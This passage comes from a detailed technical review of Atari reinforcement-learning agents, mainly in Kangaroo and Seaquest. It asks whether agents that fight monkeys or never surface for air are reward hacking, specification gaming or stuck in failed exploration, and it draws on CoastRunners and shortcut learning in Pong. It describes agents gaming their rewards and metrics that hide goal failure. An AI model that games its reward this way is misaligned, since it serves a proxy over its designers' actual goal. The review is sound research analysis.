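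However, these proofs assume exact gradients, whereas PPO estimates the gradient from a sample, and a sample without a single climb contains no direct evidence about climbing. With several states, the proofs also assume that the agent can start in any of them, but the ordinary game always starts at the bottom. The theory explains why learning to climb could be extremely slow even with exact gradients, and learning could stop altogether if PPO's samples contain no climbs.

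### A local optimum that misleads the search

A policy is at a local optimum if every small change makes it worse, even though a very different policy would be better. Researchers call a reward *deceptive* if following it leads to a local optimum of this kind. *Adaptive Combination of a Genetic Algorithm and Novelty Search for Deep Neuroevolution* (2022) illustrates this with a trip to the hundredth floor of a building. Climbing the stairs brings immediate progress, but waiting for the lift gets you there sooner. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) uses a maze in which a simulated robot is scored on how close it gets to the exit. Selecting for closeness often leads to a dead end near the exit, because the path to the exit first leads away from it.

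The previous section estimated that the *Kangaroo* agent of Ye and colleagues earns the equivalent of a 200-point punch every 60 decisions. Each decision spent walking or climbing then costs it about 3.3 points. If it could go back to punching at the same rate wherever it stopped, its score would change as follows:

- after 90 decisions away from the monkeys, it would have lost 300 points,
- after 180 decisions, 600 points,
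- after 270 decisions, 900 points,
- after a perfect climb of 365 decisions and a 1,500-point rescue, it would have gained about 280 points.

An agent that gets slightly better at climbing therefore scores worse until it can finish. A coconut on the third floor would lower the score further. PPO changes the policy in small steps, which lead the agent back to the corner.

Learning to climb may be worth much more than 280 points, because a rescue lets the game continue with a full bonus counter. Ye and colleagues' ordinary DQN agent scored 14,822 in *Kangaroo*. Another DQN agent, which learned from games played by a logic-based controller, scored 114,665 and reached the top floor in every test run. The corner is therefore only a local optimum in terms of score. But DQN and PPO maximise a discounted and possibly clipped return. The break-even distances suggest that the corner may be the better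 choice by that measure, in which case even perfect exploration would not bring the agent to the joey.

*Seaquest* is a clearer case of deceptive rewards. Coming up for air stops the agent from shooting for a few seconds but lets it shoot for much longer afterward.

### The same trap without a discount factor

Years earlier, two groups outside Darmstadt saw the *Seaquest* trap in agents trained with an *evolution strategy*, a method with no discount factor and no critic. It makes many copies of a network, changes each copy's weights slightly at random, and has each copy play the game. It then moves the original weights towards the changes that produced the highest scores. Because it compares scores for whole episodes, a reward at the end counts as much as one at the beginning.

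Conti and colleagues ran such a strategy five times in *Seaquest*. The median score levelled off early at 960 points, the value of 48 sharks. The agent went to the bottom, shot at whatever passed, and never came up for air.

*Novelty search* ignores the score and favours policies that behave differently from earlier ones. The experiment compared behaviour using the console's 128 bytes of memory, recorded at every step of a game. An agent trained this way learned to surface in all five runs, although its median score was only 1,044.5. A version that weighted novelty and score equally also learned to surface and had a median score of 2,329.7.

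A third version began with score alone and shifted weight towards novelty whenever progress stopped. It could shift the weight by only 0.05 every 50 generations, so novelty counted for at most about a fifth of the total over 200 generations. This agent's score stayed at 960. When the researchers allowed a shift every ten generations, the agent got past 960 and did as well as the equal-weight version.

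These results support the idea that the agents failed to explore, but the novelty measure may also have encouraged surfacing for air fairly directly. Conti and colleagues added up the differences between games step by step, so longer games tended to count as more novel, and an agent that surfaces survives longer. They also note that an earlier OpenAI team, using the same kind of evolution strategy with other settings, did not run into this trap.

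*Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) reports the same behaviour in *Seaquest* agents trained with two kinds of evolution strategy. Most of the agents dived to the bottom, shot left and right, and died when the oxygen ran out. The researchers did not clip rewards, and they let training episodes continue after the agent lost a life. Their six longest *Seaquest* runs ended with average scores between 947 and 2,850, so chance in training made a large difference even with the same method.

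One of their agents found a similar loop in *Qbert*, a game in which the player completes a level by hopping over all its platforms. After collecting some points, the agent waited for an enemy to come close instead of completing the level. It then jumped off the edge, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but the points for the enemy were enough to earn a new one, so it could keep repeating this.

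The Uber and Freiburg experiments rule out discounting and reward clipping as necessary causes of the *Seaquest* behaviour. They do not show that PPO gets stuck for the same reason, because PPO also has the short credit signal described above. Neither group tested *Kangaroo*, so the evidence for that game still comes only from Darmstadt.

### Early experience and missing experience

An agent could also fail because it learned too much from its first experiences. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run. They updated one agent 100,000 times on its first 100 data points, then let training continue normally. The agent had not recovered after almost a million more steps.

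In a second experiment, an agent that was updated nine times for every step it took performed badly. A fresh network given that agent's stored experience quickly learned to run well, so the first agent had collected adequate data but could no longer learn from it. Periodically resetting part of the network while keeping the data also helped in Atari games. It raised an agent called SPR's summary score on 26 games from 0.380 to 0.478, where 1 represents human performance.

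Nikishin and colleagues studied agents that keep a large buffer of old experience, whereas PPO discards its experience after every round. Their finding therefore doesn't apply directly to a PPO agent in *Kangaroo*, even though its first rewards also come from punching. The bias might affect DQN, which also keeps a buffer, but resetting a DQN agent would not teach it to rescue the joey if its buffer contained no rescues.

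A DQN agent with the usual type of network learned to climb after Ye and colleagues filled its replay buffer with the logic-based controller's games. C51 also reached the top floor in every test run after the same treatment. These results suggest that the usual failure to climb comes from missing data rather than the type of network.

The experiment shows that these networks can learn to climb when they have suitable examples, but not whether they would climb after equally thorough experience of both strategies. The controller's games may have contained few long stretches of punching in the corner, in which case the network never had a chance to learn how much reward the corner offers.

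### Whether purely neural agents are the problem

Once trained, the DQN and C51 agents that learned from the controller's games used no logic rules. They chose their moves from screen images, like the agents that stayed in the corner. A purely neural design therefore does not prevent an agent from reaching the joey's floor in *Kangaroo*.

PPO can also learn to climb. Ye and colleagues used it to train the separate skills that the controller chose among. For the climbing skill, they removed the coconuts and gave the agent a reward of 20 whenever it reached certain positions.

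A climbing skill is not always enough, though. Ye and colleagues also tested an agent in which a neural network, instead of logic rules, chose among skills. If it had the same skills as the logic-based controller, it could have climbed by choosing one of them repeatedly, which is much easier than discovering the right joystick movements. It stayed in the corner anyway and scored 10,601, so difficulty in finding the ladder can't be the whole explanation.

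The amount of training also matters. The next table compares *Seaquest* scores. For Ye and colleagues' agents, each decision counts as four frames. Noisy DQN explores by adding random noise to the network's weights, and A3C+ gives the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens.

| Agent | Figures from | Training | *Seaquest* score | Does it come up for air? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Shindo and colleagues | 25,000 episodes | 837 | No |
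| PPO | Ye and colleagues | 160 million frames | 3,247 | Keeps shooting when air is low |
| DQN | Ye and colleagues | 160 million frames | 3,259 | No separate report |
| C51 | Ye and colleagues | 160 million frames | 4,381 | No separate report |
| DQN | Conti and colleagues | 200 million frames | 4,163 | No report |
| Noisy DQN | Conti and colleagues | 200 million frames | 2,282 | No report |
| A3C+ | Conti and colleagues | 200 million frames | 2,274 | No report |
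| Evolution strategy | Conti and colleagues | 2 billion frames | 960 | No |
| Evolution strategy with novelty and score | Conti and colleagues | 2 billion frames | 2,330 | Yes |

The evolution strategy had ten times as much training as DQN but scored less than a quarter as much, so more training does not necessarily get an agent out of a local optimum. Noisy DQN and A3C+ also scored well below ordinary DQN, even though both were designed for exploration.

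The two PPO results are also quite different. An agent that never delivers six divers earns 20 points per enemy, so 837 points is about 42 enemies, close to what the evolution strategy managed without surfacing. Earning 3,247 points the same way would take about 162 enemies. Ye and colleagues' PPO agent may have aimed much better, but it seems more likely that it came up for air at least sometimes. Their picture of the agent fighting with little oxygen left shows that it makes this mistake, but not how often.

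The Darmstadt comparisons also leave out the neural agents best equipped to break the training loop. R2D2 combines a large buffer with a network that has a memory, and MuZero plans ahead with a learned model of the game. Go-Explore stores promising situations and returns to them before exploring further. Agent57 switches between policies that explore to different degrees. Neither *BlendRL* nor the study by Ye and colleagues tests any of the four, so their results support the claim that neural agents fail at these games only for standard PPO, DQN and C51 agents with limited training.

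Shindo and colleagues cite the Agent57 paper, whose subtitle is *Outperforming the Atari Human Benchmark*. In *Kangaroo*, outscoring humans would not show that an agent rescues the joey. *BlendRL* lists a human score of 2,739, and Ye and colleagues' PPO agent scored more than five times that without leaving the bottom floor. In *Seaquest*, a very high score would be better evidence, at least that the agent surfaces. An agent that never delivered a full load of divers would have to hit 5,000 enemies to reach 100,000 points, and it could hardly do that without surfacing for air.

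## What goal counts show that scores do not

A *Kangaroo* score does not show whether the agent rescues the joey, so two of the Darmstadt papers also record how far the agents get. Ye and colleagues report how often the kangaroo reaches each floor, and *GRAIL*, by Shindo and colleagues, counts completed goals in *Kangaroo* and *Seaquest*. These records confirm that high-scoring neural agents can fail to start the climb at all, and they show the same failure in agents that have explicit logic rules for reaching the goal.

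### Counting goals, floors and divers

If an agent completes the main objective $g_i$ times in episode $i$, its goal count over $N$ episodes is

$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i .$$

An agent can complete the goal several times in one episode, so $G$ can be greater than 1. A value of 0.65 could mean one rescue in each of 65 episodes out of 100, or five rescues in each of 13.

A floor rate is the share of test runs in which the kangaroo reaches a given floor. It can't exceed 100 per cent, and it includes climbs that end halfway. The number of divers delivered would similarly measure partial success in *Seaquest*, but neither paper reports it.

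*GRAIL* grew out of co-author Rößler's (2025) master's thesis, *Learning Relational Concepts in Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning*, which contains many of the same results and describes the experiments in more detail. Rößler explains in the thesis that he counted goals because the score alone is not enough to tell which actions earned it, and the count helps separate points for defeating enemies from points for finishing the level.

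A program can make these counts from the console's memory. OCAtari reads the kangaroo's position from that memory, and a program can compare her height with the heights of the four floors. Some of the modified games that Ye and colleagues used overwrite the number of divers aboard or the current level number, and software that can change these values can also read them. A program could record a delivery whenever the number of divers drops from six while the submarine is at the surface. The training software for *GRAIL* must detect completed goals in some such way, because it gives a separate reward for them. Neither paper describes its counting program, so this account of the method is a reconstruction.

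### High scores from the bottom floor

Ye and colleagues trained three standard neural agents on *Kangaroo* and obtained these results:

| Agent | Average score | Standard deviation | Runs that reached the second floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 14,592 | 491 | 0% |
| DQN | 14,822 | 1,810 | 0% |
| C51 | 13,854 | 1,021 | 0% |

The second floor is the first one above the start, so none of these agents climbed a ladder in the test. The scores and floor rates come from separate tests. The researchers measured scores by running each agent 200 times in each of 12 copies of the game. They measured floor rates by testing agents from five training runs, each with a different random seed, six times each.

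Thirty failures in thirty runs are strong evidence that these particular networks rarely, if ever, reach the second floor. An agent that reached it in one run out of ten would fail thirty independent runs in a row only about 4 per cent of the time. The evidence about the training methods is weaker because each method produced only five networks. If one training run in three produced an agent that could reach the second floor, all five would still fail about 13 per cent of the time. But all three methods failed with every seed, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

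Researchers often convert Atari scores into *human-normalised* scores so that they can compare different games:

$$\frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{random play}}{\text{human score} - \text{random play}}.$$

*BlendRL* (Shindo et al.) reports a human-normalised score of 474 per cent for its neuro-symbolic agent in *Kangaroo*. The PPO agent in the table never climbed a ladder, but it reaches 549 per cent with the same reference values, which would rank it above the neuro-symbolic agent.

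Two more agents failed in the same way. One was a PPO agent that received the list of objects and their positions as well as the screen images. It scored 14,247 but never reached the third floor, so knowing where the ladders are was not enough to make it climb. The other, the agent from the previous section whose neural network chose among ready-made skills, scored 10,601. Two agents with logic rules in the same comparison reached the third floor in 60 and 30 per cent of runs but scored only 5,351 and 2,238. Ranking by score would put the three agents that never reached the third floor above the two that sometimes did. A high score does not always mean that an agent stayed in the corner, though, as the DQN agent trained on the logic-based controller's games showed.

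Ye and colleagues report floor rates only for the ordinary version of *Kangaroo*. In a version with continuous joystick movements, their agent that chooses among skills with a neural network scored 19,854 on average, with a standard deviation of 18,586. That is higher than its score in the ordinary version, but it doesn't show whether the agent climbed. Their results for *Seaquest* and *Donkey Kong* have the same problem because they include only scores.

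### Scores and rescues in the full game

The neuro-symbolic agents in *GRAIL* use logic rules that depend on relations like "left of". A BlendRL agent uses hand-written definitions of these relations, while a GRAIL agent learns the definitions, guided by rough drafts from a language model. One version of the GRAIL agent uses drafts from GPT-4o, and the other uses drafts from Claude.

Shindo and colleagues tested these agents and a purely neural PPO agent in the full games with enemies. The averages cover three seeds and 100 episodes:

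| Agent | *Kangaroo* score | *Kangaroo* goals per episode | *Seaquest* score | *Seaquest* goals per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely neural PPO | 2,589 | 0.65 | 2,216 | 0 |
| BlendRL | 5,925 | 3.48 | 4,706 | 0 |
| GRAIL with GPT-4o | 4,993 | 0.66 | 334 | 1.05 |
| GRAIL with Claude | 8,155 | 0.79 | 868 | 0.87 |

In *Kangaroo*, the agent with the highest score completed fewer than a quarter as many rescues as BlendRL. In *Seaquest*, BlendRL had the highest score but never delivered six divers.

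The counts can also be used to estimate where the points came from. In an easier version of *Kangaroo* without enemies, every agent in the paper earned about 1,800 points per rescue, including any fruit it picked up. At that rate, BlendRL's 3.48 rescues would be worth about 6,260 points, slightly more than its whole score. The GRAIL agent with Claude made 0.79 rescues, which would be worth about 1,420 points. Its remaining 6,700 or so points, equivalent to punching 34 monkeys per episode, must have come from something else. The purely neural agent would have earned a little under half of its score from rescues.

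Rößler observed that the GRAIL agents earned the rest by moving to the far right of the screen and waiting for monkeys to climb down from the floor above. New monkeys kept arriving, and the agents defeated them before they could throw a coconut. The agents had rules for climbing, but during training they learned to give those rules almost no influence. Rößler had warned that this could happen, because the rules lead to distant rewards while the neural part can earn immediate ones. The agents kept fighting monkeys even though reaching the joey earned much more training reward than a punch.

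A neuro-symbolic design does not by itself stop an agent from pursuing minor rewards. In *Kangaroo*, both GRAIL agents complete about as many rescues as the purely neural agent. Their counts have standard deviations of about 0.2 across seeds, so the differences of 0.01 and 0.14 are weak evidence that the agents differ.

The *Kangaroo* scores are less certain than the goal counts. The scores of both GRAIL agents have standard deviations of more than 4,600 points, so GRAIL with Claude ranks above BlendRL on the basis of three training runs with widely varying scores. Rößler gives no standard deviation for BlendRL, whose results may come from a single trained agent.

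#### Why the purely neural agent rescues the joey at all

The purely neural agent's 0.65 rescues per episode seem to contradict the finding that PPO never leaves the bottom floor. The starting position probably explains the difference. Rößler trained his *Kangaroo* agents in episodes that began at random on either the middle floor, two ladders from the joey, or the upper floor, one ladder away. He also turned off the falling coconuts. If the test episodes began in the same places, an agent could rescue the joey without learning the whole route.

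The scores of nominally similar agents vary across papers for reasons like this. In *Kangaroo*, a purely neural PPO agent has an average score of 790 in *BlendRL*, 2,589 in *GRAIL* and 14,592 in the study by Ye and colleagues. The BlendRL agent scored 12,619, 5,925 and 1,482 in the same three papers, so it beat the PPO agent in the first two and lost to it in the third. Neither the scores nor the goal counts can be compared across the papers as if the agents had played the same game.

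#### The Seaquest deliveries

In *GRAIL*, Shindo and colleagues interpret the *Seaquest* results as evidence that the learned definitions lead to different behaviour, because only the GRAIL agents rescued all six divers. Rößler reports the same figures in his thesis, but he found that the GRAIL agents mostly ignored their logic rules in *Seaquest* too, and he calls the rules' contribution to the result rather insignificant. The rules gained a little influence only in the rare cases when the submarine had collected six divers.

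The thesis is more convincing here because it looks at which part of the agent was in control. The results also vary a lot between seeds. The GRAIL agent with Claude averaged 0.87 deliveries with a standard deviation of 0.98 across three training runs, so at least one run averaged no more than about 0.3 deliveries per episode.

The scores also may not match the delivery counts. A full load of divers earns at least 300 points, so the GRAIL agent with GPT-4o should get at least 315 points from its 1.05 deliveries. Its score is 334, which leaves at most 19 points for everything else, including any oxygen bonus, and a single shark is worth more than that. The standard deviation of deliveries across seeds is 0.66, which should give the score a standard deviation of about 200 points, but it is only 54.

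The results from the easier version of *Seaquest*, which had no enemies, are even harder to reconcile with the game's rules. Each agent there earned about 42 points per goal, far below the minimum of 300. The best agent completed 23.56 goals in an episode of at most 3,000 steps. If each step lasted four frames, it would have had to find six divers and bring them to the surface every eight and a half seconds. So either these scores are not in ordinary game points, or a "goal" was something smaller than a delivery of six divers. The finding that the purely neural agent and BlendRL completed no goals in the full game would still hold if a goal was something smaller, but the exact number of GRAIL's deliveries is doubtful.

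### When there are no enemies to fight

For the first stage of training in *GRAIL*, Shindo and colleagues made the games easier by removing all enemies and rewarded the agents only for completing the goal. The purely neural agent averaged 0.58 goals per episode in *Kangaroo* and 10.49 in *Seaquest*, while the GRAIL agents averaged 2.00 and more than 20.

The paper's remark about firing at enemies for minor points therefore cannot explain the neural agent's lower counts here, though it still appears next to these results in the journal version. Rößler, by contrast, describes monkey-punching in the full game, where it could happen.

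If the neural agent was trained in this stage, it received no reward until it reached the joey. An agent that seldom gets there has little to learn from, which would explain its failures in *Kangaroo*. Another experiment from the thesis supports this explanation. Rößler trained three agents that used only logic rules and had to learn the meaning of "on a ladder" and similar relations from the reward alone, without drafts from a language model. They learned to reach the joey from the upper floor or, in one case, the middle floor, but not from everywhere.

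This happened because the reward first reinforced the actions just before the rescue, and these agents attached the rules to the wrong ladders. They averaged 1,280 points, equivalent to about 0.7 rescues at 1,800 points each. That is close to the neural agent's 0.58, although these agents had no neural policy and no enemies to distract them.

The neural agent may have learned in the full game, with enemies removed only for the test. A habit of fighting could then have carried over from training. However, Rößler describes the neural agent as the same model with all control given to its neural part, which suggests that it went through the same training stage as the others.

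Comparing the two stages gives a different result for each game:

| Purely neural agent | Goals per episode without enemies | Goals per episode in the full game |
|---|---|---|
| *Kangaroo* | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| *Seaquest* | 10.49 | 0 |

Removing the monkeys did not help the agent reach the joey in *Kangaroo*. The stages also differed in training length, with 10 million steps in the first and 60 million in the second, but there is no sign here that the monkeys were the main obstacle.

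In *Seaquest*, the agent completed many goals when the game had no enemies, but none when it did. Shooting enemies may distract the agent from rescuing divers, or, more simply, enemies may kill the submarine before it can collect six divers. To test which explanation is right, researchers could leave the enemies in the game but stop rewarding the agent for shooting them. If it then rescued divers, the points for enemies would be the likely cause.

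BlendRL's results in *Seaquest* follow the same pattern. The agent averaged 20.52 goals per episode with only its logic rules in control and no enemies, but completed none in the full game with a neural network added. Its rules were good enough to rescue divers, so a lack of suitable rules can't explain its failure in the full game.

### What a goal count leaves out

BlendRL has a goal count of zero in *Seaquest*, the same as an agent that suffocates on its first dive, but it probably played more competently than that. Its 4,706 points equal about 235 enemies at the starting value of 20 points each. An agent could hardly hit that many on one tank of air, so BlendRL probably surfaced several times, perhaps with some divers aboard.

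In *Kangaroo*, the rate at which an agent reaches each floor shows where its runs fail, which a count of rescues does not. Ye and colleagues' logic-based controller reached the second floor in every run but the third and fourth floors in only 30 per cent, so most of its failures happened between the second floor and the third.

Goal counts also depend on how long an episode lasts. An agent that survives longer can complete more goals without working any faster. A time limit can also cap the count. BlendRL and both GRAIL agents averaged exactly 2.00 rescues in the first stage of *Kangaroo* training, with no variation between seeds for the two GRAIL agents. These results suggest that something in the set-up ended the episode after two rescues, in which case fast and slow climbers would get the same count. Reporting goals per minute of play as well would help with both problems.

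Researchers can also narrow the goal by changing the game. In both the study by Ye and colleagues and Rößler's thesis, *Kangaroo* stayed on its first level, which restarted after each rescue. An agent with a high goal count there has learned to rescue the joey on one screen but might fail on the next two, which have different layouts.

A goal count can itself become a target. Ye and colleagues quote the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." They apply this to ordinary game rewards, but it also holds for any measure used in their place.

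One of the researchers' own training set-ups shows the difficulty. To teach a *Seaquest* agent to come up for air, they rewarded it 1.5 for being at the surface. An agent could exploit this reward by staying there. The modified game moved the submarine to a random position each time it surfaced, so the agent had to make the trip again.

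## Whether the behaviour is specification gaming or failed exploration

An agent that punches monkeys instead of rescuing the joey may have found the behaviour that earns the most reward, or it may have missed one that earns more. The Darmstadt papers variously call the behaviour reward hacking, shortcut learning, misalignment and the result of an ill-defined reward. These labels differ in meaning and suggest different remedies.

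### What the terms mean

In *specification gaming*, the agent typically does well on the stated objective, but the objective is wrong. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) compiled a long list of examples.

*Reward hacking* often means the same, but Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave it a formal definition. It involves a proxy reward, which the agent trains on, and a true reward, which expresses what the designer wants. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected discounted returns of a policy $\pi$ under the two rewards. The pair of rewards is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

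$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A switch from one policy to the other then raises one return and lowers the other.

*Goal misgeneralisation* means that an agent has learned a goal that matches the intended one during training but not afterwards. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard example, an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2022) with the platform game *CoinRun*. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still headed for the end.

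*Shortcut learning*, a term from Geirhos and colleagues (2020), means relying on a cue that happens to accompany the right answer in the training data. An agent that does this picks the right actions in training but fails once the cue disappears.

### A test that separates the two explanations

The formal definition of hackability does not distinguish specification gaming from failed exploration. In *Kangaroo*, let points be the proxy and rescues the true reward. Ye and colleagues' PPO agent never left the bottom floor, but it outscored their agent that combines logic rules with a neural network, which reached the joey's floor in half of its runs. If the second agent rescued the joey even occasionally, the PPO agent did better on points but worse on rescues, so the two rewards are hackable. They would still be hackable if a third agent beat both on points and rescues, even though the PPO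 agent would then have failed to find a higher-scoring strategy.

Most pairs of rewards fail this standard. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot should clean three equally important rooms. If it earns a reward only for the attic, it prefers cleaning the attic alone to cleaning the other two rooms, so the rewards are hackable. If it earns a reward for the attic and the bedroom, no such conflict arises, provided the robot follows fixed plans. If policies can choose at random, the two rewards meet the standard only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

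*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this too restrictive and proposes a threshold. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the definition, a proxy is hackable if the policy that is optimal under it has a lower true return than a reference policy. An agent stuck at a local optimum has not found that optimal policy, so its failures do not show that the proxy is hackable in this sense.

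The same idea gives a practical test for the Atari agents: comparing each agent's score with that of a policy that completes the goal well, under the same reward function. The reward function is misspecified if the goal-completing policy earns less than the agent, and the agent's exploration failed if that policy earns more.

Finding one policy that completes the goal and earns more reward than the agent is enough to show that the agent's exploration failed. If the policy completes the goal clumsily and earns less, that is only weak evidence of specification gaming, because a more skilful policy might earn more.

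The answer can also depend on whether the rewards are discounted, and papers are sometimes unclear about this. Delfosse and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their PPO agents maximise undiscounted returns, but listed a discount factor of 0.99.

### CoastRunners, a clear case of gaming

*CoastRunners* is a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course, not by making progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that found an isolated lagoon and drove in a circle there, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. The agent caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored more than a player can by completing the course normally. Its score was on average 20 per cent higher than that of human players.

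The objective was at fault, judging by the score. OpenAI had included the game in a benchmark, assuming that points would reflect finishing the race. Better exploration would not have fixed this, because an agent that switched to normal racing would have scored fewer points. OpenAI does not report discounted returns, but discounting is unlikely to reverse the result, because the agent can keep collecting rewards in the lagoon at short intervals.

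### Kangaroo judged by its score

Delfosse and colleagues reached the same conclusion about *Kangaroo* in 2024. They call its reward ill-defined on the grounds that punching monkeys earns more in total than climbing to the joey. If the agent can keep punching for long enough, this is true of a single rescue, which earns at most 1,500 points on the first screen, but it appears to be false over a whole episode.

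The best evidence is the DQN agent that Ye and colleagues pretrained with logic rules. It always reached the top floor and scored 114,665, against 14,822 for ordinary DQN. They do not report how many of these points came from rescues, so the agent could in principle have earned its high score by fighting on a higher floor.

The game's bonus counter makes it very unlikely that the pretrained agent scored 114,665 without rescuing the joey. On the earlier estimate, an agent that never rescues the joey lasts about five minutes. To reach that score in five minutes, it would have to punch almost two monkeys a second, and the agents in the corner punch about one every four seconds. Unless the game gives many extra lives, the pretrained agent must have rescued the joey repeatedly, since each rescue restarts the counter without costing a life.

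Rescues may not have supplied most of the points. At 1,500 points each, 114,665 points would take 76 rescues, or about half an hour of climbing at a speed-runner's pace. A less skilful agent probably earned part of its score from monkeys and fruit along the way. Judged by score, the ordinary agents' search still failed, because a policy that completes the goal earned nearly eight times as much as one that does not.

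The test needs a skilful agent for comparison, as results from other agents show. The C51 agent with the same pretraining climbed just as reliably but scored only 8,193, well below ordinary C51. Comparing only these two agents could suggest that going for the joey earns fewer points.

The 2024 study by Delfosse and colleagues makes a similar comparison, using agents that choose actions with decision trees based on object positions. One version, given an extra reward for moving towards the joey, completed the level in every evaluation and scored 4,050. The version without it scored 2,777, and a neural PPO agent scored 790. Neither completed the level, so the agent that reached the joey also had the highest score of the three. Another PPO agent scored 13,297, but in an older version of the environment that did not randomly repeat actions.

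### Kangaroo judged by its discounted return

Most of the pretrained DQN agent's advantage comes from staying alive. By the earlier estimates, an agent in the corner earns about 50 points a second and a perfect climber about 60, not counting fruit. The climber's final score is several times higher because each rescue lets it keep playing. This advantage barely affects the discounted return, because points earned a minute later have almost no weight in it.

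At the foot of the first ladder, by contrast, staying in the corner has the higher discounted return, as the break-even distances suggested. On the same estimates, it returns about 242, compared with about 39 for endless perfect rescues, and fruit and monkeys along the route are unlikely to close the gap. By this measure, staying in the corner is probably the agent's best policy, and the problem is the objective.

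This fault comes from the discount factor that researchers chose, and from reward clipping where they used it. It doesn't come from the game's points, which favour rescue over a long episode, whereas the points in *CoastRunners* favoured the wrong behaviour.

One result from Ye and colleagues seems to contradict this conclusion. They took a neural network that scored 2,754 after logic-based pretraining and trained it further with PPO in the ordinary game, which raised its score to 131,842. If PPO's objective favours the corner, we might have expected further training to lead the agent back there.

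But PPO can get stuck in either habit, because an agent that already climbs and seldom fights at the bottom gets little experience of how much reward the corner gives, and an agent in the corner gets little experience of rescues. The result shows that ordinary PPO training can maintain and improve a habit of climbing once the agent has it, but not which habit has the higher discounted return. Researchers could test this by running both trained agents from the same starting position and adding up the discounted rewards that each was trained on. Ye and colleagues do not report this comparison.

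The 2024 study also suggests that a PPO agent can miss the joey without reward clipping. Delfosse and colleagues state that the neural agents they compared with their decision trees learned from unclipped rewards. Those agents averaged 790 points in *Kangaroo* and 837 in *Seaquest*, the same averages that the later *BlendRL* paper lists for PPO. *BlendRL* probably reused those results, in which case its PPO agents also learned from unclipped rewards, contrary to what CleanRL's default settings suggested.

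Failed exploration also explains the behaviour of the agent that scored 790 better than that of the agents that scored 14,000, because the lower-scoring agent would have given up few points by climbing.

### A divided verdict in Seaquest

No comparison in *Seaquest* is as lopsided as the one in *Kangaroo*. In Ye and colleagues' study, the neural agents, with and without pretraining, scored between 1,802 and 4,759. The PPO agent with logic-based pretraining and further ordinary training scored highest, but its lead over ordinary C51 is smaller than the standard deviation of either score. These scores are reported without a count of delivered divers, so it isn't clear which agents, if any, completed the goal.

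Better evidence comes from the 2025 study by Delfosse and colleagues, who tested agents in *Seaquest* with and without enemies. Without enemies, an agent can earn points only by rescuing divers and from the oxygen bonus on surfacing. The PPO agent scored nothing in this version, while M-DQN, a variant of DQN, scored 1,392, which is consistent with about two full loads of divers. In the ordinary game, M-DQN scored 18,170, about ten times the PPO agent's 1,836.

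A C51 agent scored even higher in the ordinary game, reaching 123,622 points. If it had only shot enemies, at 20 points each and one hit every 20 decisions, reaching that score would have taken more than two hours of play, so it very probably delivered divers too.

Agents that deliver divers can score far higher than agents that don't, so judged by score, the low-scoring agents failed at exploration. The evidence is less direct than in *Kangaroo*, because nobody counted deliveries in the ordinary game and the agents came from different research groups and training programs.

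Whether the behaviour is specification gaming or failed exploration depends partly on discounting. In Seaquest, the reward for a first load of divers is worth pursuing only if the agent can collect it soon, so an agent that ignores divers may be following its training objective. An agent that runs out of air a few seconds from the surface has failed to explore, whether judged by discounted return or by game score.

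Another agent in the 2025 study may have fallen into the oxygen trap. IMPALA, which trains one network on games played by many parallel copies, scored 951 in *Seaquest*, with a confidence interval of 945 to 958. That is close to the 960 points at which the evolution strategy of Conti and colleagues got stuck without ever surfacing. Similar scores don't prove similar behaviour, but the narrow range would make sense if the agent ran out of air at about the same point in every game.

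### Faults that appear only when the game changes

In *Pong*, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and each player scores when the other misses. The points reward exactly what the designer wants. Agents that Delfosse and colleagues trained for the 2024 study played well, but one agent's decision tree showed that it positioned its paddle based on the position of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball.

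This works because the opponent's paddle follows the ball. The researchers let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and found that the vertical positions of the paddle and the ball had a correlation of 99.6 per cent. When they made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, both the decision-tree agents and the neural agents fell to about the level of random play. Decision-tree agents trained without the opponent in their list of objects learned to play with the opponent visible or invisible.

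The 2025 follow-up study tested such changes on a larger scale. Delfosse and colleagues trained or collected agents for the ordinary games and tested them, without further training, on versions that should be no harder for a person. They also had 128 people practise an ordinary game for 10 to 15 minutes before playing both versions. The table gives average scores in the ordinary game and then in the changed one. The agents' averages leave out the highest and lowest quarters of results.

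| Game and change | PPO | M-DQN | C51 | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong*: opponent stands still after returning the ball | 18 → −15 | 20 → −16 | 5 → −13 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| *Freeway*: all cars stand still | 31 → 8 | 34 → 0 | 32 → 0 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| *Kangaroo*: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 13,588 → 81 | 7,456 → 6 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| *Seaquest*: no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 18,170 → 1,392 | 123,622 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |

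Delfosse and colleagues interpret these losses as evidence that deep reinforcement learning agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The results for *Pong* and *Freeway* support this interpretation well. In *Freeway* the player guides a chicken across a road, and crossing still earns the reward when the cars stop. An agent that had learned to cross safely should find this easy, as people did. IMPALA coped with both changes, so not all neural agents have this weakness.

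The *Kangaroo* result is weaker evidence of a shortcut because removing the monkeys also removes the agents' main source of points. An agent that earns its points by punching monkeys will score almost nothing without them, whatever visual cues it relies on. The low scores do suggest that the agents' ordinary points came from fighting, because none of the four agents averaged even 100 points, the value of a single strawberry.

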